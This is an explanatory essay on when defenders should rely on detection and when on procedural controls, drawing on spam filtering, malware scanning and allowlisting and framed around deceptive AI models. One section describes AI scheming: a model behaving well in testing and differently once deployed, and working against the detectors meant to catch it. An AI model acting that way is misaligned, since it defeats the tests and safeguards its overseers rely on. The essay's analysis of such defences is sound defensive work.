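# When to Stop Relying on Detection and Switch to Procedural Controls: Evidence from Other Fields and What It Means for Deceptive AI Models

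## Detection, procedural controls and the arithmetic of rare threats

Organisations that face hidden opponents, such as fraudsters, spies or malware writers, can defend themselves in two broad ways. They can try to recognise the opponent, or they can arrange their work so that an unrecognised opponent cannot do much harm. Banks do both. Suppose an employee takes a call from someone who claims to be the finance director of a client company and wants a large sum sent abroad today. The bank can rely on the employee to judge whether the caller sounds genuine, or it can require a second person to approve any transfer above a certain size.

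The employee's judgment of the voice is a detector, meaning any method, human or automatic, that sorts cases into hostile and harmless by examining them. *1 in 4 financial institutions report deepfake incidents* (Wilson, 2026) covers a US survey that found low confidence in employees' ability to spot scams that use AI-generated material. The second approval is a procedural control, meaning a rule or structure that limits harm without anyone needing to know who is hostile. Restricted database access and supervised exams are other examples. The main drawback of the approval rule is that it delays the real finance director as long as it delays the impostor.

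Auditors make a similar distinction, but they base it on timing. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, defines the two types of control in *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025). A preventive control acts before something goes wrong, and a detective control finds the problem afterwards. A filter that blocks suspicious payments before they leave the bank is therefore preventive, even though it works by detecting them. The two distinctions still overlap considerably. GAO says preventive controls are generally more cost-effective and work well against fraud, so it tells managers to consider them first and then add detective controls where a risk needs both.

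Most real defences are mixtures of this kind. The second approver also looks at the request and may smell a rat, so there is a detector inside the procedure. A fraud filter, for its part, is useless unless some procedure holds the payments that it flags. What matters is which of the two carries the weight, and a simple way to find out is to suppose that the detector misses. If the employee believes the impostor and the money goes, the bank was depending on detection. If the employee believes the impostor and the transfer still waits for a colleague, who rings the finance director on a number already on file, the bank was depending on procedure. (That phone call is an out-of-band check: it confirms a request through a separate channel that the requester does not control.)

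Procedural controls also fail. Segregation of duties, a standard control, requires different people to authorise a payment, hold the money and keep the books. GAO acknowledges that this separation cannot rule out fraud, because two or more employees can collude. Requiring approval only delays payments if the approver signs everything without reading it.

### Misses, false alarms and the threshold between them

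A detector's miss rate, or false negative rate, is the share of hostile cases it lets through. Its false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of harmless cases it flags. Measuring either rate requires ground truth, meaning reliable knowledge, obtained independently of the detector, of which cases were hostile. Ground truth is easy to get in some fields and barely exists in others.

Many detectors give each case a score and raise an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold chosen by the operator. Lowering the threshold reduces missed threats but flags more harmless cases, and raising it does the opposite. If the threshold is low enough, the detector flags everything, so it misses nothing but is worthless. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, illustrates the problem with a rule that treats anything with a big red nose as a clown,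 which finds every clown but also flags Rudolph the reindeer. A detector's miss rate therefore means little without its false alarm rate, and vice versa, since anyone can make one of them look good by moving the threshold.

Researchers often sum up a detector's performance across all thresholds in one number, the area under the curve (AUC). The curve plots the share of hostile cases caught against the false alarm rate. The AUC equals the chance that the detector scores a random hostile case above a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

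The AUC is useful for comparing detectors, but it can hide what a defender most needs to know, which is how many false alarms come with catching hostile cases. Suppose two detectors each have an AUC of 0.95. The first scores 90% of hostile cases above every harmless case and the rest no better than chance, so a defender can catch 90% of the hostile cases without any false alarms. The second scores 5% of harmless cases above every hostile case and otherwise sorts perfectly, so a defender with a million harmless cases would have to check 50,000 false alarms before reaching the first hostile case. For this reason, *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) advises researchers to compute the AUC only over the range of false alarm rates that an operator could handle.

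### Why most alarms about a rare threat are false

Someone who receives an alarm wants to know how likely it is to be real. The two error rates alone cannot settle that. The answer also depends on the base rate, which is the share of all cases that are hostile before any test is run. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, combines the three. With *b* for the base rate, *m* for the miss rate and *f* for the false alarm rate:

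share of alarms that are real = *b*(1 − *m*) / [*b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)*f*]

The top line counts the hostile cases that the detector flags. The bottom line adds the harmless ones that it flags as well.

If 100 of 1,000,000 actions on a computer system are hostile, a detector that catches 99% of hostile actions and has a 1% false alarm rate will flag 99 hostile actions and 9,999 harmless ones. Just under 1% of the 10,098 alarms are real. Axelsson gets the same figure for the chance that a patient has a disease that affects one person in 10,000 after testing positive on a 99% accurate test, and he admits that the result surprised him. People tend to hear "99% accurate" and forget how few cases there were to find, a mistake psychologists and statisticians call the base-rate fallacy.

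A better catch rate hardly helps. If the detector caught all 100 hostile actions, the share of real alarms would go from 0.98% to 0.99%. Nearly all the leverage is in the false alarm rate:

| False alarm rate | Hostile actions flagged | Harmless actions flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 99 | about 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 99 | about 100 | 50% |
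| 0.001% | 99 | about 10 | 91% |

The detector in the top row is still useful. It cuts a million actions down to about ten thousand, and a flagged action is roughly a hundred times more likely to be hostile than one picked at random. If a second detector of the same quality examined only the flagged actions, and its errors were independent of the first one's, it would leave about 98 hostile actions and 100 harmless ones. But two detectors that look at the same features will tend to miss the same disguised actions. The detector's usefulness also depends on what happens after an alarm. A 1% chance of fraud may justify a phone call to a customer, but it is a poor reason to end someone's career, which is part of the problem with screening employees by polygraph.

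The detector still misses one hostile action, which is among the 989,902 actions that raised no alarm. An unflagged action is almost certainly harmless, but so was any action before the detector checked it. Whether one miss is tolerable depends on how much harm a single hostile action can do. A missed spam message is a nuisance, while a missed fraudulent transfer may empty the account.

Axelsson worked through the arithmetic for intrusion detection, the automatic search for break-ins in computer activity logs. He assumed a site with a couple of dozen users, a million log records a day and two attempted break-ins a day. Each attempt would leave traces in about ten records, which gave him 100,000 events a day, two of them hostile. At a false alarm rate of one in 1,000, the site's only security officer would get about 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones. For two thirds of the alarms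 to be real, the detector would have to catch every break-in and raise a false alarm on no more than one harmless event in 100,000.

Axelsson insisted on such a high share of real alarms, even though one officer could perhaps look into a hundred a day, because he thought people stop believing an alarm that is usually wrong. He had no experiments from computer security to support this, so he relied on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants. He acknowledged that his numbers for break-ins were also guesses. When he compared his requirement with published tests, several detectors had false alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high, but a few came close to meeting it. He left open whether those few would do as well outside the test. The most ambitious of the trials gave grounds for doubt, because detection rates fell sharply when the testers used attacks that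 were new to the detectors.

### Opponents who adapt

The medical version of the example leaves out adaptive opponents, who change their behaviour in response to the detector. A disease does not change because doctors have a new test for it, at least in the short run, so error rates measured last year are a fair guide to this year's. Fraudsters and spies, however, notice which of their attempts fail and try something else.

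*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) gave an early mathematical account of the problem. Existing learning methods could keep up with data that drifted over time, but they did not allow for data that changed because of the detector itself. The paper treats the situation as a game in which the opponent loses something for each feature of a case that he alters and gains something if the altered case gets through. He looks for the alterations that would get the case through with the smallest loss, and makes them only if that loss is less than the gain. A spammer, for example, will not garble a message so badly that it no longer sells anything.

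So adapting takes effort, and an adaptive opponent does not beat every detector. A detector that measures something hard to fake can last a long time, while one that relies on a superficial habit of the opponent may be out of date within weeks. An obvious weakness of the model is that it assumes each side knows what the other stands to gain and lose. Dalvi and colleagues thought this unlikely in practice, though they expected each side could make a rough guess.

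Adaptation also affects how to interpret a benchmark, a fixed collection of labelled cases on which researchers score their detectors. The collection dates from before the detector went into use, so its hostile cases come from people who had no chance to respond to it. A high score is therefore good evidence of how the detector handles those cases, but much weaker evidence of how it will handle next year's hostile cases.

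Benchmarks can mislead even when no attacker adapts. Arp and colleagues trained two detectors of malicious Android apps on harmless apps from Google's store and malicious ones from Chinese stores, roughly the mixture a careless researcher would end up with. When they repeated the experiment using only apps from Google's store, the first detector's miss rate rose from about 4% to 15%, and the second's from 12% to 27%. One of the first detector's five strongest signs of a harmless app was a web address belonging to Google's store, so it had partly learned to tell the stores apart. Its overall accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, so anyone who looked at accuracy alone would have seen little wrong.

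Arp and colleagues also reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found at least three of ten common errors in every one. In more than half, the researchers had, at least in part, tested their detector only in the laboratory or failed to consider properly how someone might attack it. Arp and colleagues advised assuming, in most cases, an adversary who studies the detector and looks for its weak points. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) still tells researchers to consult their list of errors before designing an experiment.

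When adversaries adapt, some defenders improve the detector again, and others switch to controls that don't depend on detection. The science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* faced this choice in 2023, when it closed to new submissions under a flood of AI-written stories. It later reopened, saying that it had an adequate way to tell human from machine writing. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race*, doubt that any editor or technology can keep telling the two apart. They think outlets that want only human work will have to limit submissions to authors they trust. This is a procedural control, and it would make it harder for a magazine to discover new writers.

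### Deceptive AI models

The hardest version of the problem may be an AI model that deceives the people who test it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as a system's attempt to cause a false belief in someone in order to bring about some outcome, so a model that is merely wrong does not qualify. Scheming is the use of strategic deception to get around the developers' tests and safeguards while the model pursues goals they did not intend. For instance, a model might behave well during testing and differently once in use. A model that understood its situation well enough to do this could also work against the methods meant to catch it, which would make it an adaptive opponent. Smith and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, argue that researchers also lack examples they can confidently label as strategic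 deception or as honesty, and without those nobody can measure a detector's miss rate. They still think a detector with any signal would be worth having.

The comparison uses seven older contests between defenders and people or states with something to hide, from email spam to secret nuclear tests, because each left a record of how well detection worked and the results range from success to failure. None is a perfect analogy, if only because defenders can copy, retrain and examine the inside of an AI model they built, which they can't do with a spammer or spy.

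## Email spam: filters that held with help from sender rules

Spam still made up 44.99% of global email traffic in 2025, according to the security company Kaspersky (2026). Figures like that can make it seem that spam filters lost their arms race. Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) came close to saying so in *Spamalytics*, where they wrote that each new defence had changed how spammers delivered their messages but had not significantly changed the spam problem.

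But filters have done much better at their job, which is to keep spam out of inboxes. Gmail stops more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, or nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day, according to *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (Kumaran, 2023). If the share were exactly 99.9%, about 15 million messages a day would get through, or roughly one every five or six months for each of Gmail's 2.5 billion users.

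These are Google's own numbers, and Kumaran doesn't say how Google counts misses or how much legitimate mail the filter wrongly blocks. In an older, independent test, Kanich and colleagues arranged for a botnet (a network of hijacked computers under one operator's control) to send its spam to test accounts they had opened at the big free providers. Of the messages advertising an online pharmacy, Gmail put about 7 in 100,000 in the inbox, Yahoo about 2 and Hotmail none. A commercial filter at the researchers' own department, on slightly lenient settings, let through about 130 in 100,000. The test was short and covered only a few spam campaigns, so its results can't be used to rank the providers, but they do suggest that very low miss rates were possible even then.

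### How a filter learns from words

Today's filters use large machine-learning models. A much simpler one, which the programmer Graham (2002), in *A Plan for Spam*, described, already shows why the problem was tractable. Graham took about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones and counted how often each word appeared in each pile. Let *s* be a word's appearances in spam divided by the number of spam messages, and *h* be twice its appearances in legitimate mail divided by the number of legitimate messages. Graham doubled the second count on purpose, to reduce false alarms. The word's spam probability is then:

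*p* = *s* / (*s* + *h*)

A word that appears 40 times in the spam and 5 times in the legitimate mail has *s* = 1% and *h* = 0.25%, so *p* is 0.8. Graham kept every probability between 0.01 and 0.99 so that no single word could determine how an email was classified, and he assigned 0.4 to words the filter had never seen.

When a new message arrives, the filter picks out the fifteen words whose probabilities are furthest from 0.5 and combines them with Bayes' rule:

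*P* = *p*₁*p*₂…*p*₁₅ / [*p*₁*p*₂…*p*₁₅ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*₁₅)]

Graham's filter classed a message as spam if its *P* was above 0.9. In his mail, "madam" had a spam probability of 0.99 and "shortest" about 0.05. A message containing only those two words would score 0.83 and reach the inbox, because "shortest" partly offsets "madam". A rule that checks for a single word can't weigh evidence this way. Flagging every message that contained "click" caught 79.7% of Graham's spam, with a false alarm rate of 1.2%. The combined filter missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 and raised no false alarms, though Graham tested it only on his own mail.

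The formula treats words as independent pieces of evidence, which they are not. It also assumes that an email is as likely to be spam as legitimate before its words are considered, which is nearly true. Because spam is so common, the base-rate problem barely affects spam filters. If 45% of email is spam, as Kaspersky reports, and a filter catches 99% of it with a 1% false alarm rate, about 99% of the filter's alarms are real. When one action in 10,000 was hostile, the same error rates meant that only 1% of alarms were real.

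Spam filters also have plenty of ground truth. Graham wanted every user to have two delete buttons, one of them for spam, so that every deletion would train the filter. Recipients can usually recognise spam in seconds, and their judgement comes close to defining it, since spam is more or less whatever they don't want. This makes it harder for spammers to adapt. If they misspell a suspicious word to evade the filter, users report the new messages, and the misspelling soon becomes stronger evidence of spam than the original word, because honest people hardly ever write it.

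Google now does this on a very large scale. Wen (2024) reported in *Email scams surge over the holiday* that a new language model for Gmail blocked 20% more spam and reviewed 1,000 times more user-reported spam each day than before. Users also reported 35% fewer scams in the first month of that holiday season than a year earlier. Wen credited the drop to all the security features Gmail had launched over the year, so we can't tell how much of it was due to the model.

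User reports alert a provider to missed spam much faster than to false alarms, though, because people see the spam that reaches their inbox but seldom check the spam folder for legitimate mail. Graham noticed that a better filter makes this worse, because users stop checking what it catches. He thought false alarms did most users far more harm than missed spam.

Graham also predicted that good enough filters would make spam unprofitable and spammers would stop sending it. Kaspersky's figure shows that they did not.

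### Making senders identify themselves

Email's original design lets a sender write any address in the "From" line, much as anyone can write any return address on an envelope. A filter that has learned to trust a bank's messages is then of use to anyone who can forge the bank's address. Three standards deal with this, and all of them rely on records that the owner of a domain (the part of an address after the @ sign) publishes in the internet's public directory of names:

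- **SPF** (Sender Policy Framework) is a list of the servers that may send mail for the domain. The receiving provider checks whether the message came from one of them.
- **DKIM** (DomainKeys Identified Mail) is a cryptographic signature on the message. The receiver verifies it with a key that the domain owner has published, which also shows that nobody has altered the signed parts on the way.
- **DMARC** (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) ties the other two to what the reader sees. SPF and DKIM can both pass for a domain that the reader never notices, so DMARC requires the domain in the "From" line to match one that passed. The owner can also ask receivers to reject mail that fails, send it to the spam folder or do nothing.

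None of this shows that a sender is honest. A spammer can register a domain, set up all three and pass every check. But they can't pass as somebody else's domain, and complaints about their messages will count against their own domain. Some domain owners also set the system up badly. *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025), a large study of SPF records, found misconfigured ones and describes how the researchers wrote to every operator concerned.

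For years authentication was largely voluntary. In October 2023 Google and Yahoo announced that they would require it from bulk senders starting in February 2024. Google defines these as anyone sending about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts. Bulk senders must use all three standards, offer one-click unsubscription from marketing mail and process requests within two days. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* also tells them to keep the share of messages that users report as spam below 0.1% and never let it reach 0.3%. Delivery already suffers above 0.1%, and a sender above 0.3% loses access to Google's help with delivery problems until the rate has stayed below that level for seven consecutive days. Yahoo set the same 0.3% limit but did not define a bulk sender, according to GMass, which sells bulk-mailing software.

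The authentication rule is a procedural control because it applies to honest shops and spammers alike. The complaint limit is a mixture of detection and procedure. It still relies on people to recognise spam, but it applies to a sender's overall record, so a spammer who gets one message past the filter can still be caught.

Enforcement has since become stricter. Microsoft adopted similar rules for its consumer email services and said it would reject non-compliant bulk mail from May 5, 2025, according to dmarcian, a company that sells DMARC services. Google began increasing its own enforcement in November 2025, including temporary and permanent rejections, and its guidance still included a notice of this change in August 2026.

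Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* reports figures that Google gave to *Forbes*. Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages, a drop of 265 billion in 2024, and 50% more bulk senders followed good security practice. Valimail sells email authentication, and the figures measure compliance rather than the amount of spam. Much of the drop may have come from careless but honest companies fixing their settings. That would still help, because Kumaran's argument for the rules was that attackers hide among badly configured legitimate senders.

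Gmail's published blocking rate doesn't show how much the sender rules added. Google said Gmail blocked "more than 99.9%" of spam before the rules took effect, and *Gmail's protections are strong and effective* (2025) gives the same figure. The rate could still have risen from 99.90% to 99.95%, which would halve the spam that reaches inboxes.

### What it costs to sell by spam

Filters and sender rules can hurt a spammer without stopping every message, because very few messages earn anything. Kanich and colleagues measured how few by infiltrating the Storm botnet and altering the instructions that passed through the researchers' own machines. Storm kept sending spam it would have sent anyway, but the links now led to harmless copies of the advertised sites, where they could count visitors.

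| Stage of the pharmacy campaign | Number |
|---|---|
| Messages that Storm tried to send | 347.6 million |
| Messages that mail servers accepted (estimate) | 82.7 million |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 |
| Visitors who reached the purchase page | 28 |

The researchers counted those 28 visitors as sales, or one sale for every 12 million messages. They cite an estimate of just under $80 to have someone else send a million spam messages. At that price, each sale would have cost close to $1,000, surely more than most orders brought in. The campaign was probably profitable only for someone who could send messages much more cheaply, for instance by running the botnet himself. Twenty-eight sales is a small sample, but a business with such thin margins is sensitive to anything that lowers the response rate or raises the cost.

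Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011), in *Click Trajectories*, looked for the part of such a business that would be hardest to replace. From August to October 2010 they gathered nearly a billion web links from spam, visited the sites and grouped them by the sales organisations behind them. They then attempted 120 purchases with prepaid Visa cards, of which 76 went through far enough to reveal the seller's bank. Web hosts and companies that register domain names were plentiful, so a spammer who lost one could find another, but only 13 banks handled the purchases. A handful of those banks handled payments for 95% of the spam-advertised drugs, replica goods and software.

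Discover's *How to stop spammers* reported the researchers' suggestion that Visa and Mastercard could refuse to settle payments to known spammers' accounts. This would still require detection to identify the merchants, but spammers would find a test purchase much harder to evade than an email filter. One bank's parent company soon dropped the customer involved. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) nevertheless warned against expecting spam to end, because spammers had recovered from major setbacks before and much of their mail did not directly sell goods.

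An older proposal, which failed, would have made senders do some computation for each message. *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (1992), by Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor, suggested a small puzzle that the sender's computer would solve in a few seconds. Someone writing to a friend would never notice the delay, but a spammer with millions of messages would need a great deal of computing power. This control was about as purely procedural as any email has had, because the receiver could check the answer almost instantly and would not have to judge the message.

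Its weakness was that spammers use other people's computers. If each puzzle takes ten seconds, one machine can send 8,640 messages a day and a botnet of 10,000 machines can send 86 million, with the machines' owners paying for the electricity. A charity with a million subscribers and one computer would need nearly four months to send a single newsletter. *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (Laurie and Clayton, 2004) used data from a large internet provider and found that puzzles hard enough to deter spammers would also prevent significant numbers of legitimate senders from carrying on as before. The sender rules of 2024 avoid this problem because authentication takes an honest company some work to set up and almost none per message.

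### When one message is enough

Business email compromise does not require sending many emails. A criminal poses as an executive or a supplier, sometimes from an account he has broken into, and asks an employee to pay an invoice or send money to a new bank account. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counted 24,768 complaints from the public about this fraud in 2025. It put the losses at $3 billion, second only to investment fraud, which is about $120,000 per complaint. Most of the money went by wire transfer, according to CyberScoop.

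Nearly everything that helps filters catch ordinary spam is missing when a criminal emails an employee a fake payment request. The message may be the only one of its kind, so the filter has no earlier copies to learn from. It imitates normal business mail, and an employee who believes it won't report it until the money is gone. A message from a hijacked account can pass SPF, DKIM and DMARC because it comes from the right server, and a message from a domain that differs from the supplier's by one letter can pass them too. The criminal sends far fewer than 5,000 messages a day, and Google's sender rules don't cover mail to its business customers' accounts anyway. Missing one message in 1,000 is an excellent result for pharmacy advertisements but not good enough when a single miss can cost $120,000. Companies therefore need a control on the payment itself, such as a second approval or confirmation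 through a separate channel.

AI could make ordinary spam more like this by writing a different, polished message for each recipient. Graham's filter worked partly because spammers used a narrow range of language, and a language model can remove that weakness. But it can't give a new domain a good reputation or stop recipients from complaining. A filter also only has to judge whether anybody wants a message, which is easier than judging whether a machine wrote it.

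So far, the evidence that AI helps phishing emails fool readers is clearer than the evidence that it helps them get past filters. Microsoft found that people clicked on 54% of AI-automated phishing emails and 12% of others, according to The Register's *2025 Digital Defence Report*. Click rates measure what people do with the emails they see, not whether more of those emails get past filters. The FBI's complaints for 2025 include 22,364 about fraud that used AI, with losses of nearly $893 million, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*. Only a little over $30 million of that came from business email compromise, according to a count that the website TrendFlows credits to the law firm Alston & Bird. That is about 1% of all business email compromise losses, but the count is probably too low because victims usually can't tell whether AI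 wrote a fluent email.

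## Malware: from recognising bad programs to restricting what may run

Malware is any program written to harm a computer's user or owner, for example by stealing data or encrypting files for ransom. It is harder to detect than spam because a scanner has to predict what a program will do when it runs, and a program can delay its harmful behaviour until a certain date or until it reaches a certain computer. A single miss can also be very damaging, since one infected computer may give an attacker a way into a whole company.

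For years scanners relied mainly on signatures, which are strings of code that analysts have found in known malware and that harmless programs hardly ever contain. *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) sketches a simple virus that writes "1234567" in the first line of every program it infects, and a scanner that refuses to run any program with that first line. The scanner catches this virus every time, but it misses a version that writes "123456" instead.

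Signatures produce few false alarms, but no one can write a signature for a program until someone has caught a copy of it. Malware writers exploited this by making their programs change automatically. A polymorphic virus encrypts its main code and varies the decryption routine from copy to copy. Mark Washburn wrote an early one, 1260, in 1990. A metamorphic virus rewrites all of its code with each generation while keeping its function, much as 5 + 2 and 9 − 2 give the same result. A signature taken from one copy may then fail to match any other.

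### Why there can be no perfect virus detector

Cohen also proved that this contest has no final winner. He defined a virus as a program that can infect other programs by altering them to include a copy of itself, possibly a changed one. Suppose someone has built a perfect detector, D, which examines any program and always gives the right answer. An attacker can then write a program, C, that works like this:

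1. C runs D on C's own code.
2. If D classes C as a virus, C stops without infecting anything.
3. If D classes C as harmless, C infects another program.

Suppose a program C consults a detector D and infects other programs only if D classifies C as harmless. If D classifies C as a virus, C never infects anything, so D has raised a false alarm. If D classifies C as harmless, C spreads, so D has missed a virus. D is wrong either way, so a perfect detector can't exist. Improving D doesn't help, because the attacker can write a new C that consults the improved version.

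A similar argument shows that no program can always tell whether two pieces of code are versions of the same virus. *Metamorphism* (2026) restates both results in its mathematical treatment of self-rewriting code. Cohen argued that detecting viruses by their behaviour instead of their appearance runs into the same limit.

Evans's *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* gives a proof that doesn't depend on C, which may seem contrived because real malware seldom carries a copy of the scanner. The proof takes any program, redirects everything it writes to a throwaway copy of the files, and adds a final step that infects a real file. The modified program is a virus if the original eventually finishes, and harmless if the original runs forever. A perfect virus detector could therefore tell whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no program can do.

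Both proofs show only that no detector can judge every possible program without a miss or a false alarm. They put no lower limit on how often a detector errs on the programs people write, so a miss rate of one in a billion would be compatible with them. They even allow a detector that never misses, as long as it raises some false alarms. Evans points out that the theory also assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has. With finite memory, an exhaustive check is possible in principle, but it would take an astronomically long time.

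Cohen thought defenders might accept some false alarms and some missed viruses to catch a large number of others. He wrote that defenders can detect any particular virus but attackers can evade any particular detector, and he expected the balance between detection and evasion to keep shifting. The four decades since have roughly matched that expectation.

### Watching what programs do

Behaviour-based detectors look for suspicious actions. A program that replaces thousands of documents with encrypted versions is probably ransomware, whatever its code looks like. The detector may run a suspect program in a simulated computer first, or watch it on the real one and stop it partway. Rewriting the code doesn't help the attacker, who has to change what the malware does. But backup and encryption software also works through thousands of files, so the detector needs a threshold for how much of this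 activity to allow, and Cohen had already noticed that an attacker who knew the threshold could stay below it.

In 2014 Brian Dye, a senior vice president at Symantec, then one of the largest antivirus companies, told *The Wall Street Journal* that antivirus "is dead". He estimated that it caught about 45% of attacks. He had a commercial reason to say this, because Symantec was moving into services for finding and removing intruders.

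Twelve years later, the products do very well in tests. AV-Comparatives' *Business Security Test March-April 2026* (2026) exposed 16 products to 200 live threats, such as malicious web addresses. Every product blocked at least 191, and two blocked all 200. They also stopped between 96% and 100% of 1,000 recent malware samples, and none raised a false alarm on common business software.

The trade-off between misses and false alarms still appears in individual products' results. Elastic's product, which the company had set to "aggressive", missed nothing in either test but flagged between 31 and 65 harmless programs in a collection of less common software. Bitdefender's product missed five of the 1,000 samples and flagged at most five of the harmless programs.

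The German laboratory AV-TEST got similar results that spring. Selinger (2026), in *16 security solutions for Windows 11 clients in companies*, reported that seven of 16 products caught all of the nearly 25,000 samples. The testers also copied nearly 1.5 million harmless files to the computers, and no product flagged more than one, a false alarm rate below one in a million. Axelsson had wanted a rate of one in 100,000 for intrusion detection, which is a different task.

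These tests may overstate how well the products work in practice. A laboratory can only test with malware that somebody has already recognised, and most of AV-TEST's samples had been circulating for days. An attacker targeting a particular company can privately test a program against the same products before using it. The makers also chose their products' settings for AV-Comparatives' test, and some business products come with all their protection switched off.

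Neither laboratory reports a separate miss rate for malware written with AI's help. Selinger notes that criminals use AI to adapt their malware faster, and some of the samples were brand new, so the high scores are at least weak evidence that AI has not made the detectors ineffective. CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) counts 89% more attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" in 2025, but that figure doesn't measure how many got past a detector.

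Detection looks much worse in data on actual break-ins. In the cases that the security company Mandiant investigated in 2025, the intruders had typically been inside for 14 days before anyone noticed, up from 11 days in 2024. For espionage, and for North Koreans who had got themselves hired as IT workers, the median was 122 days, according to Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026). Victims found the first evidence of the break-in themselves in 52% of all cases, up from 43% in 2024. In 44% of ransomware cases, the victim learned of the attack from the attackers.

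These figures are consistent with the tests. Companies call Mandiant after something has gone wrong, so its cases leave out the attacks that scanners stopped. Many intruders also use no malware. They log in with a stolen password and use the tools they find. CrowdStrike reports that 82% of its detections in 2025 involved no malware, and the figure in its *2025 Global Threat Report* (2025) was 79%. These are a vendor's numbers from its own customers, but they suggest that a near-perfect malware scanner would now address only a minority of intrusions.

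A correct alarm may also come too late if a person has to read it before anything is done. According to CrowdStrike, the average criminal intruder took 29 minutes to move from the first computer to others, and the fastest took 27 seconds.

### Running only approved programs

A scanner lets a program run unless it finds something wrong. Allowlisting reverses this, so that nothing runs unless somebody has approved it. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's cyber security and electronic intelligence agency, calls this application control. ASD's *Implementing application control* (2011), which the agency last updated in 2023, accepts three ways of identifying an approved program:

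- **Hash rules** use a short fingerprint that the computer calculates from the contents of a file. Any change to the file changes the fingerprint. CERT NZ's *Enable application control* considers this the strongest kind of rule, but every software update needs a new entry.
- **Publisher rules** rely on code signing. A software company signs its programs with a secret key, and the computer checks the signature against a matching public key. Updates then pass without extra work, but so does anything else that someone signs with that key.
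- **Path rules** approve everything in certain folders, which is safe only if ordinary users can't put files there.

Cohen's proof is no obstacle to any of these controls, because comparing a fingerprint with a list doesn't require predicting what the program will do. A virus that rewrites itself is still an unapproved program. Whoever draws up the list must still make the hard judgment about which programs to trust, but they can take more time over it and have far fewer programs to consider.

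App stores do this for millions of people. Reviewers and automatic scanners examine each app, and the phone then runs only what the store has approved. This procedure still relies on detection, which can miss malware. In 2026 AV-Comparatives found malware in files on Fab.com, an online marketplace run by the games company Epic Games, according to its *Real-World Threats Demand Real Results*.

An attacker who can't get onto the list can try to use the identity of someone who is on it. Stuxnet, the malware discovered in 2010 that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, included components signed with keys stolen from two Taiwanese hardware companies. In the SolarWinds attack of 2020, intruders broke into the supplier and hid malicious code in an update to its network software. SolarWinds signed the update as usual, and as many as 18,000 customers installed it. A publisher rule would have let both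 through. The idea was already old. Cohen had described a compiler, a program that turns source code into runnable software, that secretly added a back door to the login program and copied the same trick into every new version of itself.

Intruders can also misuse programs that are on the list for good reason, a practice known as living off the land. Windows comes with many powerful tools, and most allowlists approve them by default. Microsoft has a list of approved programs that attackers are known to abuse, and ASD therefore recommends blocking them. This puts a blocklist inside the allowlist, and somebody has to keep it up to date, much as with signatures.

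The March 2026 attack on the medical device maker Stryker shows how much damage attackers can do with ordinary functions. Hackers linked to Iran triggered factory resets on more than 200,000 devices in 79 countries, according to AV-Comparatives' *Independent Testing Shows Which Business Security Products Actually Hold Up* (2026). Because administrators also wipe devices legitimately, the case seems a better argument for limiting who can reset 200,000 devices at once than for choosing a good security product, which is how the institute's chief executive uses it.

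### Limiting what a program can reach

That kind of limit, called least privilege, gives each person and program only the access the work requires. Cohen's first experiments, in 1983, showed why it matters. He hid a virus in a new program for displaying file structures and announced the program on a university system's bulletin board. A virus acts with the rights of whoever runs the infected program, so it only had to spread until someone with full rights ran an infected program. This took less than an hour in all five attacks, and less than five minutes in one. Such attacks are much harder when administrators do their everyday work from an ordinary account and use the powerful one only when they need it.

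Separating networks also limits the damage, because an infection in one part can't spread to the rest unless a user with access to several parts carries it between them. Cohen concluded that complete isolation was the only provably safe policy, but that hardly anyone could work that way.

Separation also has to fit the threat. In 1984 Cohen tested a virus on a system with military-style security levels, where users could not read material above their own level or write to a level below it. Those rules kept secrets from leaking to lower levels, but they let users at higher levels run programs from lower ones, so the virus spread upward without breaking any rules.

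If other defences fail, a company that can restore its files has less reason to pay a ransom, but having backups may not be enough. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* (Woods and Seymour, 2024) cites an industry study that found no statistical difference in how often ransomware victims with and without backups paid. The payment rate was 65% among victims who were able to recover and 84% among those who were not. Woods and Seymour remark that this is somewhat circular, but it does suggest why security agencies tell people to test their backups.

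### What the measurements show

Woods and Seymour reviewed 18 studies that linked security measures to real incidents. The most useful study for comparing detection with procedure came from the insurance broker Marsh, which matched companies' questionnaire answers with their later insurance claims. Companies that used hardening, which means removing or restricting software features that attackers could exploit, were 5.58 times less likely to make a claim.

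| Measure | Main type | Reduction in claims |
|---|---|---|
| Hardening | Procedural | 5.58 |
| Managing privileged accounts | Procedural | 2.92 |
| Monitoring of computers | Detection | 2.23 |
| Security training | Mostly detection by staff | 1.76 |
| Email filtering | Detection | 1.56 |
| Multi-factor authentication | Procedural | 1.44 |

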